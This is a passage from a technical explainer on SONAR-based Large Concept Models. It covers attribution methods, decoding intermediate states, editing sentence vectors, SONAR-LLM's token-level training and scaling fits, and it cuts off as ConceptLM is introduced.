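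The scores are also hard to summarise. Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, the largest 5% of scores added up to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. To get it below 5 points, Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the token pairs. For two six-token sentences, that is 29 of the 36 pairs. Many scores are negative and cancel others, so a short list of the most important words can be misleading.

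Their experiments also show the problem with the encoder's final token lists, which SONAR averages. In one example, "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence. The word had a negative score for an intermediate layer, meaning that it lowered the similarity, but not for the final lists, where 95% of all scores were positive.

No one appears to have published token attributions for SONAR or for an LCM. The exact method would be awkward to use, because Möller and colleagues had to fine-tune their encoders after shifting the vectors and replacing cosine similarity with a dot product. Their best encoder became only slightly worse, with its rank correlation with human judgments falling from 87.6 to 85.9 out of 100. But fine-tuning SONAR's encoder would change the vectors, and an LCM's predictor and decoder were both trained on the old ones. Opitz and colleagues mention an approximate version that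 works on unmodified encoders.

An explanation of similarity also wouldn't show which parts of the context the predictor used. If we compared "Anna will travel on 13 May." with the first sentence of the context, the table might well match the date with the platform number, because both contain 13. That would help explain why SONAR gives the two sentences similar vectors. But we would get much the same table if a person had written the sentence about Anna, so the table wouldn't show that the predictor used the platform number.

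The equation for a single sentence seems more useful here. It holds for any differentiable encoder, without shifting or fine-tuning. It splits the difference between a sentence vector and the reference vector into one vector for each input token. A developer could compute these vectors for SONAR and use the predictor's Jacobian to estimate how each one affects the prediction. The problems with diffusion would still apply, and Möller and colleagues caution that such scores show which features matter for a prediction but not why.

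### Decoding the predictor's intermediate states

We can also examine the predictor's intermediate computations rather than trace a word backwards. *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for this called SentenceLens. It works on the model we discussed earlier under the paper's newer title, *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction*. That model is adapted from GPT-2 and predicts one vector for each reasoning step. Normally, the decoder takes only the last layer's vector as input. SentenceLens gives it the hidden states of earlier layers, and the decoder turns each one into a sentence. The logit lens, an older tool, similarly turns the hidden states of earlier layers in ordinary models into single tokens.

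One question is why a hungry person would go fishing. As the model computed the first step, layer 19 of 36 decoded as a statement that people who eat a lot have more energy, and layer 22 as a statement that hungry people try to satisfy their hunger. The last layer decoded as "If you are hungry, you are likely engaging in an activity that requires sustenance." Hwang and colleagues describe this as a gradual shift in focus.

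Another example asks why you would take a bus to work, and the correct answer is "commute". The state at layer 20 decoded to a sentence about commuting before the model had finished its first step. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that the correct answer often appears early and that such states could be useful in training. But "commute" is also the first of the five options in the question, so the layer may only have been representing a word from its input.

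A decoder writes a sentence from any vector, so a readable sentence isn't evidence that the hidden state has that meaning. One control is to decode states from an unrelated question, or random vectors of the same size, and check whether the sentences are clearly less relevant to the original question. To show that a state affects the answer, a researcher would have to change the state and see whether the answer changes, for example by replacing the state that decodes to a sentence about commuting with one from a question about holidays. Hwang and colleagues show examples without such tests, and they describe the idea that intermediate states are naturally decodable as a hypothesis.

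The decoded text may leave out useful information that the vectors contain, which could explain their other results. On CommonsenseQA, a model that reasoned in vectors got 35.5% of the questions right. A token model that wrote out its reasoning got 35.7%, and one that answered directly got 23.3%, so the vectors evidently helped. Yet when Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the decoded steps of such models, the steps scored lower than written reasoning, especially for soundness.

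Results on the logic puzzles in ProsQA suggest the same. Training the vectors to stay close to those of specific sentences lowered the score from 92.6% to 81.6%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that solving the puzzles is easier when the model keeps track of several possibilities at once, and that training toward a single target sentence makes this harder. If a vector contains several possibilities, the sentence decoded from it may show only one.

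Applying SentenceLens to a SONAR-based LCM would require converting the hidden states first, because those in the 7-billion-parameter model have 4,096 numbers and SONAR's decoder takes 1,024. A developer could use the predictor's output layer for this, but that layer was trained only on the final hidden states.

Diffusion LCMs are better suited to this analysis because they estimate the complete clean vector at every step. Decoding all 40 estimates for Anna's journey would show roughly when "13 May" first appears. One could then remove sentence 1 from the context for only the first ten steps, or only the last ten, and see which change eliminates the wrong date. This would add the causal test that SentenceLens lacks, though it would still identify an input sentence rather than a word.

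### Attribution scores for summaries

Barrault and colleagues report an attribution score for their 7-billion-parameter LCM, but it measures something else. They used two classifiers from SEAHORSE, a dataset for evaluating summaries. The first, SH-4, estimates the probability that the source supports all the information in a summary. The second, SH-5, estimates the probability that the summary captures the source's main ideas. Here are the results on XSum:

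| Summaries written by | ROUGE-L | Overlap with source | SH-4 (support) | SH-5 (main ideas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 0.108 | 0.352 | 0.418 |
| T5-3B | 17.11 | 0.221 | 0.680 | 0.450 |
| Gemma-7B | 18.20 | 0.177 | 0.546 | 0.446 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.22 | 0.162 | 0.633 | 0.621 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.35 | 0.186 | 0.687 | 0.658 |
| LCM | 23.71 | 0.106 | 0.358 | 0.284 |

Gemma, Mistral and Llama are token models trained to follow instructions. T5 is an older, smaller token model fine-tuned for this task. The overlap column is based on shared three-word sequences.

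The LCM's summaries are the closest to the human ones in wording, but its SH-4 score is far below those of the token models. The human summaries score just as low. Barrault and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may be biased towards text from large language models. Alternatively, the low human score may be correct. An XSum reference summary is the opening sentence of a news article and the source is the rest, so the summary can easily contain a name or date that the source lacks. The LCM may have learned to write in a similar style and add details of its own. Deciding between these explanations would require checking the summaries against the articles by hand.

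On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the differences are much smaller. The LCM has an SH-4 score of 0.723, the human summaries have 0.683, and the four token models have between 0.740 and 0.780. The LCM's ROUGE-L score is 36.47, slightly above those of the three instruction-tuned models and below T5's 37.56.

The ranking changes on LCFO, a set of long documents with a median of 7,214 tokens. Barrault and colleagues asked for summaries at 5%, 10% and 20% of the original length. These are the results for 10%:

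| Model | Actual length | ROUGE-L | Overlap with source | SH-4 (support) | SH-5 (main ideas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 15.0% | 29.25 | 0.164 | 0.377 | 0.194 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.9% | 25.00 | 0.537 | 0.660 | 0.306 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 42.85 | 0.243 | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| LCM | 8.9% | 29.38 | 0.202 | 0.623 | 0.183 |

Across the three lengths, the LCM's SH-4 score is between 0.61 and 0.63, and Llama's is about 0.49. A general bias towards large language models wouldn't explain this gap, because it should favour Llama here too. Mistral scores highest, at about 0.66, but its summaries didn't follow the requested length and were about half as long as the documents. They share so much text with the source that a high score is easier to get.

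The LCM's summaries overlap with the source no more than Llama's do, so copying doesn't explain its lead. But they are shorter, and a shorter summary has fewer claims that could be unsupported. They also seem to miss more of the content, with an SH-5 score of 0.183 against Llama's 0.310. Vague summaries could produce both the lead and the lower SH-5 score. It is unclear how reliable the classifiers are on documents of this length.

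The LCM has high SH-4 scores, which measure attribution, on these documents. Barrault and colleagues write that its summaries can be attributed to the source because its SH-5 scores are high, but they probably meant SH-4. The LCM's SH-5 scores are only 0.18 to 0.20, the lowest or second lowest of the four models at every length.

SH-4 compares two texts, so it would give the same score whichever model had written the summary. Causal attribution identifies what made a particular model write it, and the two can disagree in either direction. The sentence "Anna will travel on 13 May." depends on the first sentence of its context, as the removal test showed, but that sentence contradicts it, so SH-4 should be low. If a source and its summary both mention Halifax, Nova Scotia, SH-4 should be high. But the decoder might have written "Scotia" after "Halifax, Nova" from almost any vector, in which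 case changing that word in the source would not change the output.

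## Editing and constraining single words

Barrault and colleagues say the LCM's explicit hierarchy makes "local interactive edits by a user" easier, but they don't test this. Their experiments cover next-sentence prediction, stories, summaries, expanded summaries, other languages and planning. A copy of the code's guide on Ecosyste.ms covers training, fine-tuning and evaluation but doesn't mention an editing tool.

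Suppose an LCM has written "Anna has an interview in Lyon on 12 March", but the date should be 14 March. With a token model, the user replaces "12" with "14" and the model continues from the corrected text. With an LCM, the user can correct the text and encode it again, constrain the decoder while it writes, move the sentence vector, or sample a new sentence. Each method can fail at a different point because the visible text is separate from the predictor's input.

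### Correcting the text

The most obvious method is to type "14" and have SONAR encode the corrected sentence. The program then puts the new vector into the context, the sequence of vectors that the predictor reads. The visible text is exactly what the user typed, because the decoder doesn't generate it.

But the predictor receives only the vector. SONAR's xsim++ errors showed that it can give very similar vectors to two sentences that differ in one number, so the predictor's output may still be based on an interview on the 12th. The user can't tell whether the correction had any effect until the LCM writes something that depends on the date. A token model can also fail to use a corrected date, but at least "14" has its own position in the model's input.

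The program also has to store the text. If it kept only the vectors and decoded them whenever the user opened the document, "interview" might turn into "meeting", and the date might change back. Barrault and colleagues note that SONAR's decoder tends to paraphrase because it learned from translation. The decoder fine-tuning in *Omnilingual SONAR* probably wouldn't prevent this, because it uses a translation loss, which rewards a correct translation rather than an exact copy. Text takes little space compared with the vectors. Meta needed 15 to 20 terabytes for the vectors of one terabyte of text, and its training files already store each vector next to its sentence.

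If Anna's sentence is the third of ten, the LCM wrote the last seven with the old date in its context. As with a token model, the user can either keep those seven and check them for contradictions or have the model write them again.

### The predicted vector and the re-encoded one

For a sentence $s$ that the LCM has written itself, the context could hold either the vector $\hat v$ that the predictor produced or $\text{encode}(s)$, which SONAR computes from the decoded text. The two are almost never identical, because a prediction rarely exactly matches the vector of a real sentence.

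Barrault and colleagues' description clearly implies that the LCM continues from the predicted vector rather than from a re-encoding of the decoded text, though they don't say so outright. In their description, the LCM generates a sequence of vectors, which SONAR then decodes. When they estimate the computation, they count encoding the input, predicting and decoding, but no second encoding step. They also contrast the LCM with SentenceVAE, another sentence-level model from 2024, which uses different vector spaces for its input and output and so has to decode each prediction and encode the text again before it can continue. That contrast would make little sense if the LCM also re-encoded its output.

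Correcting a date by re-encoding the sentence therefore changes two things at once. If $s'$ is the corrected sentence, the vector in the context changes by

$$\text{encode}(s') - \hat v = \underbrace{\text{encode}(s') - \text{encode}(s)}_{\text{new date}} + \underbrace{\text{encode}(s) - \hat v}_{\text{re-encoding}}$$

The part from re-encoding would be there even if the user had changed nothing, and it could easily be larger than the part from the date.

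The published distances don't determine how far the predicted vector is from the re-encoded one. On ROCStories, Two-Tower's L2 and round-trip L2 scores correspond to typical distances from the true next vector of 0.483 for the predicted vector and 0.481 for the re-encoded one. By the triangle inequality, the typical distance between the predicted and re-encoded vectors could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.96. For Base-LCM, it must be at least 0.066.

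So if the story takes a different turn after the correction, the cause may be the re-encoding rather than the new date. Perhaps $\hat v$ lay between a sentence about Anna's interview and one about a job offer, and the next sentence would have mentioned the offer. The decoder wrote only about the interview, so re-encoding the text removes the offer from the context.

A developer could separate the two effects by continuing the story from $\hat v$, from $\text{encode}(s)$ and from $\text{encode}(s')$, with the same starting noise each time. Any difference between the continuations from $\text{encode}(s)$ and $\text{encode}(s')$ must come from the date. The developer could also add only the change in date to the prediction:

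$$\hat v + \text{encode}(s') - \text{encode}(s)$$

This keeps whatever else the prediction contained, although the result may not be close to the vector of any real sentence.

If the program re-encoded every sentence as it went, a correction would change only the date. The context would also more closely resemble the real sentence vectors the predictor was trained on. But the predictor would lose anything the decoder left out of the text, such as the job offer.

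### Constraining the decoder

SONAR's decoder has a softmax over its vocabulary at every step, so a program can constrain it in the same ways as a token model. Suppose that after "Anna has an interview in Lyon on", the decoder gives "12" a probability of 0.97, "14" 0.004 and "15" 0.001.

The program can ban "12", but this raises the probability of "14" to only 0.13, because the other 0.026 belongs to other tokens. The vector still encodes 12 March, so the decoder may well write "the twelfth of March" instead. If the tokenizer splits "12" into "1" and "2", the program has to ban the combination without banning either digit elsewhere.

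Forcing the right word is more reliable. The program supplies "Anna has an interview in Lyon on 14" as the decoder's output so far, and the decoder continues, probably with "March."

The program can also restrict the decoder to a list of permitted tokens. If the interview could be on the 14th or the 15th, the program might allow only those two numbers, and their probabilities would become 0.8 and 0.2. These probabilities are weak evidence of which date is right, because they come from a vector that encodes the 12th. They mostly reflect how easily the decoder mistakes the 12th for each of these dates.

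A ban or a restriction makes sentences with a date less probable, so beam search might choose one without a date, such as "Anna has an interview in Lyon soon." The program therefore has to check the complete sentence as well as each step.

All these constraints act only on the text. In a token model, a forced word becomes part of the input for every later prediction. In an LCM, the predictor has already produced its vector when the decoder starts, and that vector stays in the context whatever the decoder writes. If the vector encodes an interview on 12 March and the decoder is forced to write 14 March, the next sentence might still be "She is taking the train the evening before, on 11 March." To prevent this, the program has to re-encode the constrained sentence, which has the same limits as correcting the text by hand.

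Bans on topics or names would run into the same problem. If a developer bans a politician's name, the decoder might write "the minister" instead, while the context still refers to that politician and the predictor continues a story about them.

Fixed formats such as JSON are harder still to enforce. JSON uses nested brackets, so the program that enforces it has to track which brackets are open across decoder runs. It can force the decoder to close a bracket, but the predictor may have produced a vector for another entry in the list. The decoder then has to reconcile that vector with a constraint that the predictor was not given.

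### Moving the sentence vector

A developer can also edit the vector directly and decode it into a new sentence. This is a roundabout way to correct Anna's date, because anyone who can write the corrected sentence can encode that instead. It makes more sense for changes that are hard to make by hand, such as making a thousand reviews more polite.

The simplest version adds the same offset to every sentence vector $z$:

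$$\phi(z) = z - v_1 + v_2$$

For a change of date, $v_1$ would be the average vector of many sentences that mention 12 March and $v_2$ the average for 14 March. If the two groups are otherwise alike, everything except the date cancels out. But 14 March is Pi Day, so sentences with that date may mention mathematics more often, and the offset would then add a little mathematics to the sentence about Anna's interview. Using pairs of sentences that differ only in the date would avoid this.

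An offset of fixed size is still a poor fit for SONAR, because one that suits short sentences is probably too large for long ones. SONAR computes a sentence's vector by averaging one list of numbers per token, so the same change to one token's list moves the vector of a six-token sentence ten times as far as that of a sixty-token sentence. The tenfold ratio is only a rough guide, because changing a word also affects the other tokens' lists.

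Mai, Pappas and colleagues (2020), in *Plug and Play Autoencoders for Conditional Text Generation*, trained a network to choose a different offset for each sentence. Each layer of the network adds a correction to the vector it receives:

$$y^{(j)} = y^{(j-1)} + V^{(j)}\,\sigma\!\left(W^{(j)} y^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $V^{(j)}$ and $W^{(j)}$ are learned tables of weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The sentence encoder and decoder stay frozen, as in an LCM.

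To change the sentiment of a review, Mai and colleagues trained the network to produce a vector that one classifier labels with the new sentiment, that points in a similar direction to the original, and that a second classifier can't distinguish from the vectors of real sentences. This last term in the loss is meant to keep the vectors in the region the decoder was trained on. In a separate test on simplifying sentences, the term improved the results for some weights, and the choice of weight made a large difference. The network also did consistently better than a similar one without pure offsets, which they attribute to starting close to the original vector, and so close to the vectors of real sentences.

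#### How much of the sentence survives

They tested the method on Yelp reviews, turning negative sentences into positive ones. A separate classifier judged whether the sentiment had changed, and self-BLEU measured how much of the original wording was left. These are the results at each method's most successful setting:

| Method | Sentiment changed | Self-BLEU | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average offset | 96.8% | 6.5 | 0.5× |
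| Gradient steps | 94.9% | 10.8 | 70× |
| Learned offset and gradient steps | 93.1% | 18.1 | 2,820× |
| Learned offset | 87.1% | 22.1 | 1× |

The fixed offset comes from earlier work on denoising autoencoders. The gradient method adjusts each vector in small steps until the sentiment classifier predicts the target sentiment. Mai and colleagues ran both methods on their own autoencoder, so all four rows use the same autoencoder.

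The methods that change the sentiment most often also preserve the least of the original sentence. Replacing one random word in each of a set of ten-word sentences gives a self-BLEU score of about 74, and replacing four gives about 22. Judging by their self-BLEU scores, the learned offset changed roughly four words in ten, and the fixed offset more than five. The real numbers are higher if the changed words tend to be adjacent, because BLEU penalises scattered changes more.

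Changing sentiment often takes more than one new word, and milder settings preserve more of the text but succeed less often. The autoencoder was also small, with one layer each in its encoder and decoder, and its own copying errors must account for some of the loss. Still, even the most conservative of these methods is far from changing one date and leaving everything else alone.

Learning an offset takes little labelled data. With sentiment labels for only 10% of the reviews, the results were close to those with all the labels, as long as the autoencoder had trained on all the text. For an LCM, the autoencoder training is already done, since SONAR comes fully trained.

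The sentence simplification test used 296,402 training pairs of ordinary and simple English. The learned offset scored 34.7 BLEU against reference simplifications, compared with 23.3 for the best of four conventional models that also had to pass the sentence through a single vector. But Mai and colleagues point out that models without this restriction had done much better on the same task. When a rewrite has to keep most of the original, a model seems to do much better if it has access to the original words as it generates the new ones.

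#### Editing through SONAR's vectors

SONAR reconstructs text well enough that the sentiment figures may understate its performance, but recent work with it has had other goals. *SPARTA* uses SONAR's vector space to generate paraphrases that test image-analysis systems. Paraphrasing means changing the wording while preserving the meaning, which is a different task from changing a date and leaving the rest of the sentence alone.

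In the experiment that mixed sentences about a park and a library, the only change at the midpoint was that "run" had become "walk", so moving a SONAR vector can change a single word. But the experimenters didn't choose which word would change first, and a user who wanted to change the park to a library and keep "run" would have had no obvious way to do it.

There appear to be no published figures on changing one word or number by editing a sentence's SONAR vector. A simple test would be to take a few thousand sentences with dates, shift each sentence's vector to change the date, decode it, and count how often the new date appears and how often every other word stays the same. Decoding the original vectors as well would show how many of the unwanted changes occur without any edit.

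### Sampling the sentence again

With a diffusion LCM, the user can keep generating sentences until one has the right date. If that date is 14 March and 2% of samples mention it, this takes 50 attempts on average, or about 4,000 predictions at Meta's usual settings. If an earlier sentence gives the date as 12 March, the share of samples that mention 14 March may be close to zero. Base-LCM always predicts the same vector for the same context, so trying again doesn't help.

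A new sample is not guaranteed to keep anything from the old sentence. It might read "Anna is nervous about 14 March", leaving out the interview and Lyon. The user can require those words too, but each added condition rules out more samples. Adding "The interview is on 14 March." to the context before sampling should help more than drawing more samples.

A developer could keep more of the old sentence by adding only a moderate amount of noise to its vector and letting the predictor remove that noise. Numbers are among the details that noise destroys most easily, so the date might change while the interview and Lyon remain. But the procedure doesn't make the 14th more likely than any other day. Barrault and colleagues don't report trying this method.

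Resampling has an advantage over forcing a word because the decoder writes the new text freely from the new vector, so the text should agree with the context as well as any other sentence does. The new sentence may also be more internally consistent. If the original said "Thursday 12 March", changing only the number would leave the wrong weekday, whereas a new sample might say "Saturday 14 March".

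### Editing whole sentences

An LCM is much more convenient for editing whole sentences. Because SONAR encodes each sentence separately, a program can delete, replace or reorder sentences without changing the other vectors. It can also reuse stored vectors, which is faster than encoding the sentences again. One of Meta's GPUs can load more than 20,000 stored vectors per second but encodes only 300 to 400 sentences per second. The predictor still has to recompute its internal states for everything after the change.

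Anyone can also reorder sentences in ordinary text with a word processor and give the result to a token model. Reordering sentence embeddings differs mainly in computing time.

Translation is a clearer gain. The SONAR decoder can decode the same vectors into another language without running the predictor again. If a user corrects Anna's date and re-encodes the sentence, French and Swahili versions decoded from the new vector should both have the new date. A constraint on the English decoder would change only the English text. The user would still have to check the date in each language, since the decoder can get it wrong in just one of them.

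The LCM reads only the text that comes before a sentence, which limits its ability to replace one in the middle of a text. If the user deletes the third of ten sentences and asks for a new one, the LCM writes it without taking the last seven into account. The new sentence might have Anna turn down the interview that she attends in the fifth sentence. INSET, a 2020 system that Barrault and colleagues describe, predicts the vector of a missing sentence with a network that reads the text on both sides of the gap. An LCM would probably need something similar to support local edits well.

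The LCM with plans may come closest to what Meta had in mind. It predicts its plan for each new paragraph as a vector. A user could decode that plan, change "Anna prepares for her interview" to "Anna cancels her interview", encode it again and let the LCM write the paragraph. This edit would be at the higher level of the hierarchy, where the exact wording matters much less. But the published experiment measured only the coherence of the finished text, so it's unclear how closely the LCM follows its own plans or would follow a user's.

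## Bringing token-level training back

An LCM is trained to predict sentence vectors, not token probabilities. In 2025, Dragunov and colleagues introduced SONAR-LLM, which still predicts one SONAR vector per sentence but learns from the token probabilities that the decoder computes from that vector. Three other designs from late 2025 and 2026 keep token-by-token output and add a level above it for sentences or short groups of tokens.

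### Training through a frozen decoder

SONAR-LLM's predictor is a transformer with the same layer design as Llama 3. Like Base-LCM, it reads the vectors of the preceding sentences and outputs a single vector for the next one, without any random noise. During training, the program passes that vector to SONAR's frozen decoder and looks up the probability of each token of the true next sentence. The loss is

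$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \log p\big(s_{t,i} \mid s_{t,<i},\, f(e_{<t})\big)$$

Here $s_{t,i}$ is token $i$ of sentence $t$, $e_{<t}$ is the sequence of SONAR vectors for the earlier sentences, and $f$ is the predictor. Dragunov and colleagues omit the preceding tokens $s_{t,<i}$ from their printed formula, but Khamadeev and Dragunov (2025), in *Sentence-level text processing proved to be comparable to traditional LLMs*, explain that the decoder receives them. Training therefore uses teacher forcing at two levels. The predictor receives the vectors of the true earlier sentences, and the decoder receives the true earlier tokens of the current sentence.

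The gradient passes from the token probabilities back through the decoder and the predicted vector to the predictor, and only the predictor's weights change. This restores the contrast between right and wrong tokens that squared error lacks. Suppose the next sentence is "Six trains leave for Lyon." and its vector is at a squared distance of 0.01 from that of "Two trains leave for Lyon." If a model trained on squared error predicts the second vector instead of the first, its loss is only 0.01. If the same mistake makes the decoder give "Six" a probability of 0.01, SONAR-LLM's loss at that token is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, however close the two vectors are.

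The loss doesn't include the distance to the true vector, so the predictor can output any vector from which the decoder writes the right words, even one unlike anything SONAR's encoder produces. The rule for ending a text could then fail, because it requires the predictor's output to have a similarity above 0.98 to the vector of "End of sequence." A developer could instead use the decoder's probability for that sentence, since the loss fits it to how often texts end.

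### An exact likelihood

The probability that an LCM writes a sentence is an integral over all the vectors it might have predicted. Like Base-LCM, SONAR-LLM always predicts the same vector for the same context, so only the decoder's factor remains:

$$p(s \mid c) = \prod_i p\big(s_i \mid s_{<i},\, f(c)\big)$$

This product is exact, so it does not need CALM's repeated samples or STAR-LDM's variational bound. A developer can compute perplexity, score multiple-choice answers and set a temperature in the usual way. Unlike Base-LCM, SONAR-LLM also uses the product's negative logarithm as its training loss.

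In the earlier example, the committee was equally likely to approve or reject Anna's application. If SONAR-LLM predicts a vector that encodes only the approval, the decoder might give "approved" a probability of 0.97 and "rejected" 0.01 after "The application was". The loss at that word, averaged over the two outcomes, is then 2.32. If the vector instead leads the decoder to give each word 0.49, the loss is 0.71. Training therefore favours the second vector, and the uncertainty appears in the decoder's output probabilities, as it would in a token model's.

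If the program passes $f(c)$ back to the predictor as context for the next sentence, the next prediction is the same whether the decoder wrote "approved" or "rejected", so the text might have Anna celebrating a rejection. Re-encoding the decoded sentence and using that vector instead avoids this. It also makes the likelihood of a whole text the product of its sentence likelihoods, so a teacher-forced perplexity describes the system that writes the text.

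### How much doubt one vector can express

SONAR's decoder was never trained on vectors that represent two different continuations at once. Whether SONAR-LLM can represent uncertainty well depends on how the decoder handles such vectors.

For the ideal decoder in the section on confidence, which learned from equally common sentences with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in their vectors, the probability of sentence $k$, with vector $a_k$, is

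$$p(k \mid v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{v \cdot a_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a_k\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is a softmax over sentences. With only two candidates, the predictor can produce any odds between them by moving $v$ along the line that joins their vectors. The difficulty comes when a third sentence lies on that line, as with the two restaurant reviews whose midpoint decoded as excellent food with slow service. The logit of a sentence exactly halfway between $a$ and $b$ exceeds the average of their two logits by

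$$\frac{\lVert a - b\rVert^2}{8\sigma^2}$$

whatever vector the predictor chooses. Take a squared distance of 8 and $\sigma = 1$. If the predictor makes the good and the bad review equally likely, each gets 21% and the mixed review gets 58%. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the mixed review gets 96%. So this decoder can't express "either everything was good or everything was bad" without making the mixed review the most likely of the three.

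The real decoder is a deep network that responds much more flexibly to its input. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) describes an extreme case from earlier research, in which training just two input vectors made a frozen language model reproduce hundreds of tokens in a single pass. Suitable input vectors can evidently control much of what a frozen network produces. But in that experiment, an optimiser fitted the vectors to a known text. SONAR-LLM has to predict a suitable vector from the context alone, and spreading probability correctly over several possible sentences is a different task from reproducing one.

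A token model also has to produce a great many probabilities from a few thousand numbers. But it can use the whole context again at each token, while SONAR's decoder gets all its information about the context from one vector of 1,024 numbers.

The best available evidence comes from a later version of the SONAR-LLM paper, in which Dragunov and colleagues trained the decoder together with the predictor. This consistently lowered the cross-entropy during pretraining, so freezing the decoder had kept the model from fitting the text as well as it could. The frozen decoder might represent uncertainty poorly, or it might just have been trained on other kinds of text.

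SONAR-LLM appears to have no published calibration test. Its loss rewards correct probabilities, which is the main condition Nakkiran and colleagues give for expecting good calibration. Their argument also requires that the model can easily correct an overconfident answer, but a frozen decoder may prevent some corrections. Testing calibration would be easier than with a diffusion LCM because it would not require drawing samples. One could collect all the tokens the model gave a probability of about 70% and count how many were right.

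### Stories

Dragunov and colleagues compared SONAR-LLM with a token model and two LCMs built with Meta's code, one trained on squared error and the other by diffusion. They trained all four on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, for four passes through the data. They used several model sizes, with the token model ranging from 39 million to 900 million parameters. At the same depth and width, SONAR-LLM has fewer trainable parameters (700 million at the largest size) because it doesn't learn its own token embeddings.

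GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then rated 512 stories from each model. The models received the first two sentences and wrote the rest, and GPT-4o rated only their part. These are the scores out of 10 at the largest size:

| Model | Grammar | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Token model | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Diffusion LCM | 3.9 | 2.9 |

SONAR-LLM closes about 60% of the gap between the diffusion LCM and the token model on both measures. It makes one prediction per sentence, while an LCM with Meta's usual diffusion settings makes about 80.

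The gap between SONAR-LLM and the token model nearly disappeared when the models had to continue a story, whether they were given its first two sentences or its first half. Dragunov and colleagues compared the continuations with the original using BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that SONAR-LLM often slightly surpassed the token model, but in the later version they claimed only that it matched it.

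The two results needn't conflict. Overlap with one reference sentence is a crude measure of grammar, and with the short context the models had to write only one sentence, whereas mistakes can build up over a full story. In one published example from the 900-million-parameter model, a girl puts a cake in the oven and then, when it is done, takes it "out of the house". The second sentence is grammatical, but "house" is the wrong noun for the context. The decoder had no access to the sentence about the oven, so the vector had to supply that detail. One would expect this kind of error from this design, although token models make it too and one example doesn't show how common it is.

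### Summaries and exact numbers

For summaries, Dragunov and colleagues trained larger models, with 1.3 billion parameters by the token model's count, on textbooks, Wikipedia and two sets of news articles. These are the results from single runs in the first version of the paper, on 512 articles from each set:

| Model | XSum ROUGE-L | XSum METEOR | CNN/DM ROUGE-L | CNN/DM METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
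| SONAR-LLM | 19.3 | 15.2 | 16.0 | 10.4 |
| Token model, beam search | 18.7 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 16.5 |
| Token model, most probable token | 18.9 | 14.9 | 18.7 | 14.1 |
| LCM with squared error | 12.2 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Diffusion LCM | 12.0 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 5.1 |

SONAR-LLM does about as well as the token model on XSum, where a good summary is one newly written sentence. It does worse on CNN/DM, a set of CNN and Daily Mail articles, where good summaries have three sentences and often copy from the article. Copying phrases is harder when the predictor receives the article only as sentence vectors. But the longer summaries also leave more room for errors to accumulate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

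The two LCMs in this table are weak baselines. Meta's own LCM, with 7 billion parameters and further training on instructions, scored 23.71 in ROUGE-L on XSum. The figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the method can do much better than these two models do. SONAR-LLM's lead is good evidence that training on tokens helps small models with limited training, but much weaker evidence about large models.

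In the later version, Dragunov and colleagues tested unfreezing the decoder. Summaries didn't improve measurably, but accuracy rose from 21.6% to 41% on the needle-in-a-haystack tests in the RULER collection, which hide a number or code in a long text and require the model to return it exactly. This difference fits the earlier finding that SONAR vectors preserve numbers and identifiers less reliably than ordinary words, which make up most of a summary.

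Even after this improvement, the model got the number wrong in almost six out of ten cases. Training the decoder can't recover information that the frozen encoder left out or that the predictor failed to extract. All the experiments were in English, and a decoder that has adapted to English text and to one predictor's vectors may get worse at writing SONAR's other 199 languages.

### Fitted losses in different units

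Dragunov and colleagues also fitted a curve to each model's validation loss as the number of parameters $N$ grows:

$$L(N) = aN^{-\alpha} + b$$

The constant $b$ is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have, and the exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks:

| Model | $a$ | $\alpha$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 4.06 × 10<sup>5</sup> | 0.791 | 1.24 |
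| SONAR-LLM | 2.09 × 10<sup>3</sup> | 0.569 | 1.73 |
| LCM with squared error | 3.21 × 10<sup>4</sup> | 0.515 | 199 |
| Diffusion LCM | 1.58 × 10<sup>5</sup> | 0.485 | 84.0 |

The losses in the first two rows cannot be compared with those in the last two. The first two rows give token cross-entropy, while the last two give squared errors between vectors, whose size depends on how the program scales and sums them. Multiplying all of a model's losses by ten would multiply $a$ and $b$ by ten without changing the model. The 115-fold difference between the lowest possible losses of SONAR-LLM and the LCM with squared error therefore does not mean that SONAR-LLM's is 115 times better. Even the first two rows are comparable only if both models divide the text into the same tokens.

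Changing the units doesn't affect $\alpha$, so Dragunov and colleagues can compare the exponents and call SONAR-LLM's a strong one. But halving the excess squared error isn't equivalent to halving the excess cross-entropy, because a small improvement in distance can determine whether a number comes out right or make no difference to the text. The high $R^2$ (above 0.995 for every model) is also less impressive than it sounds, because each curve has three free constants and is fitted to only five sizes.

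The curves show that these models had almost stopped improving with size. At 700 million trainable parameters, the first term of SONAR-LLM's curve is about 0.02, against a floor of 1.73. This isn't surprising, because children's stories are simple, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how SONAR-LLM would compare with a token model on harder text at ten or a hundred times the size.

The estimate of how much computation SONAR-LLM needs is also tentative. Dragunov and colleagues calculate that a 600-million-parameter SONAR-LLM needs less computation than a token model once the input exceeds about 4,096 tokens. Their count includes SONAR's encoder and decoder, but it assumes 60 tokens per sentence, while Barrault and colleagues assumed 10 to 20 for their LCM. With shorter sentences, SONAR-LLM would have more vectors to process for the same text, so the input would have to be longer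 before it needed less computation than a token model.

### ConceptLM: concepts as hints for a token model

Another way to keep the token-level loss is to leave the token model in place. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, describe ConceptLM, whose concepts cover four tokens each instead of a sentence. It processes text in these steps:

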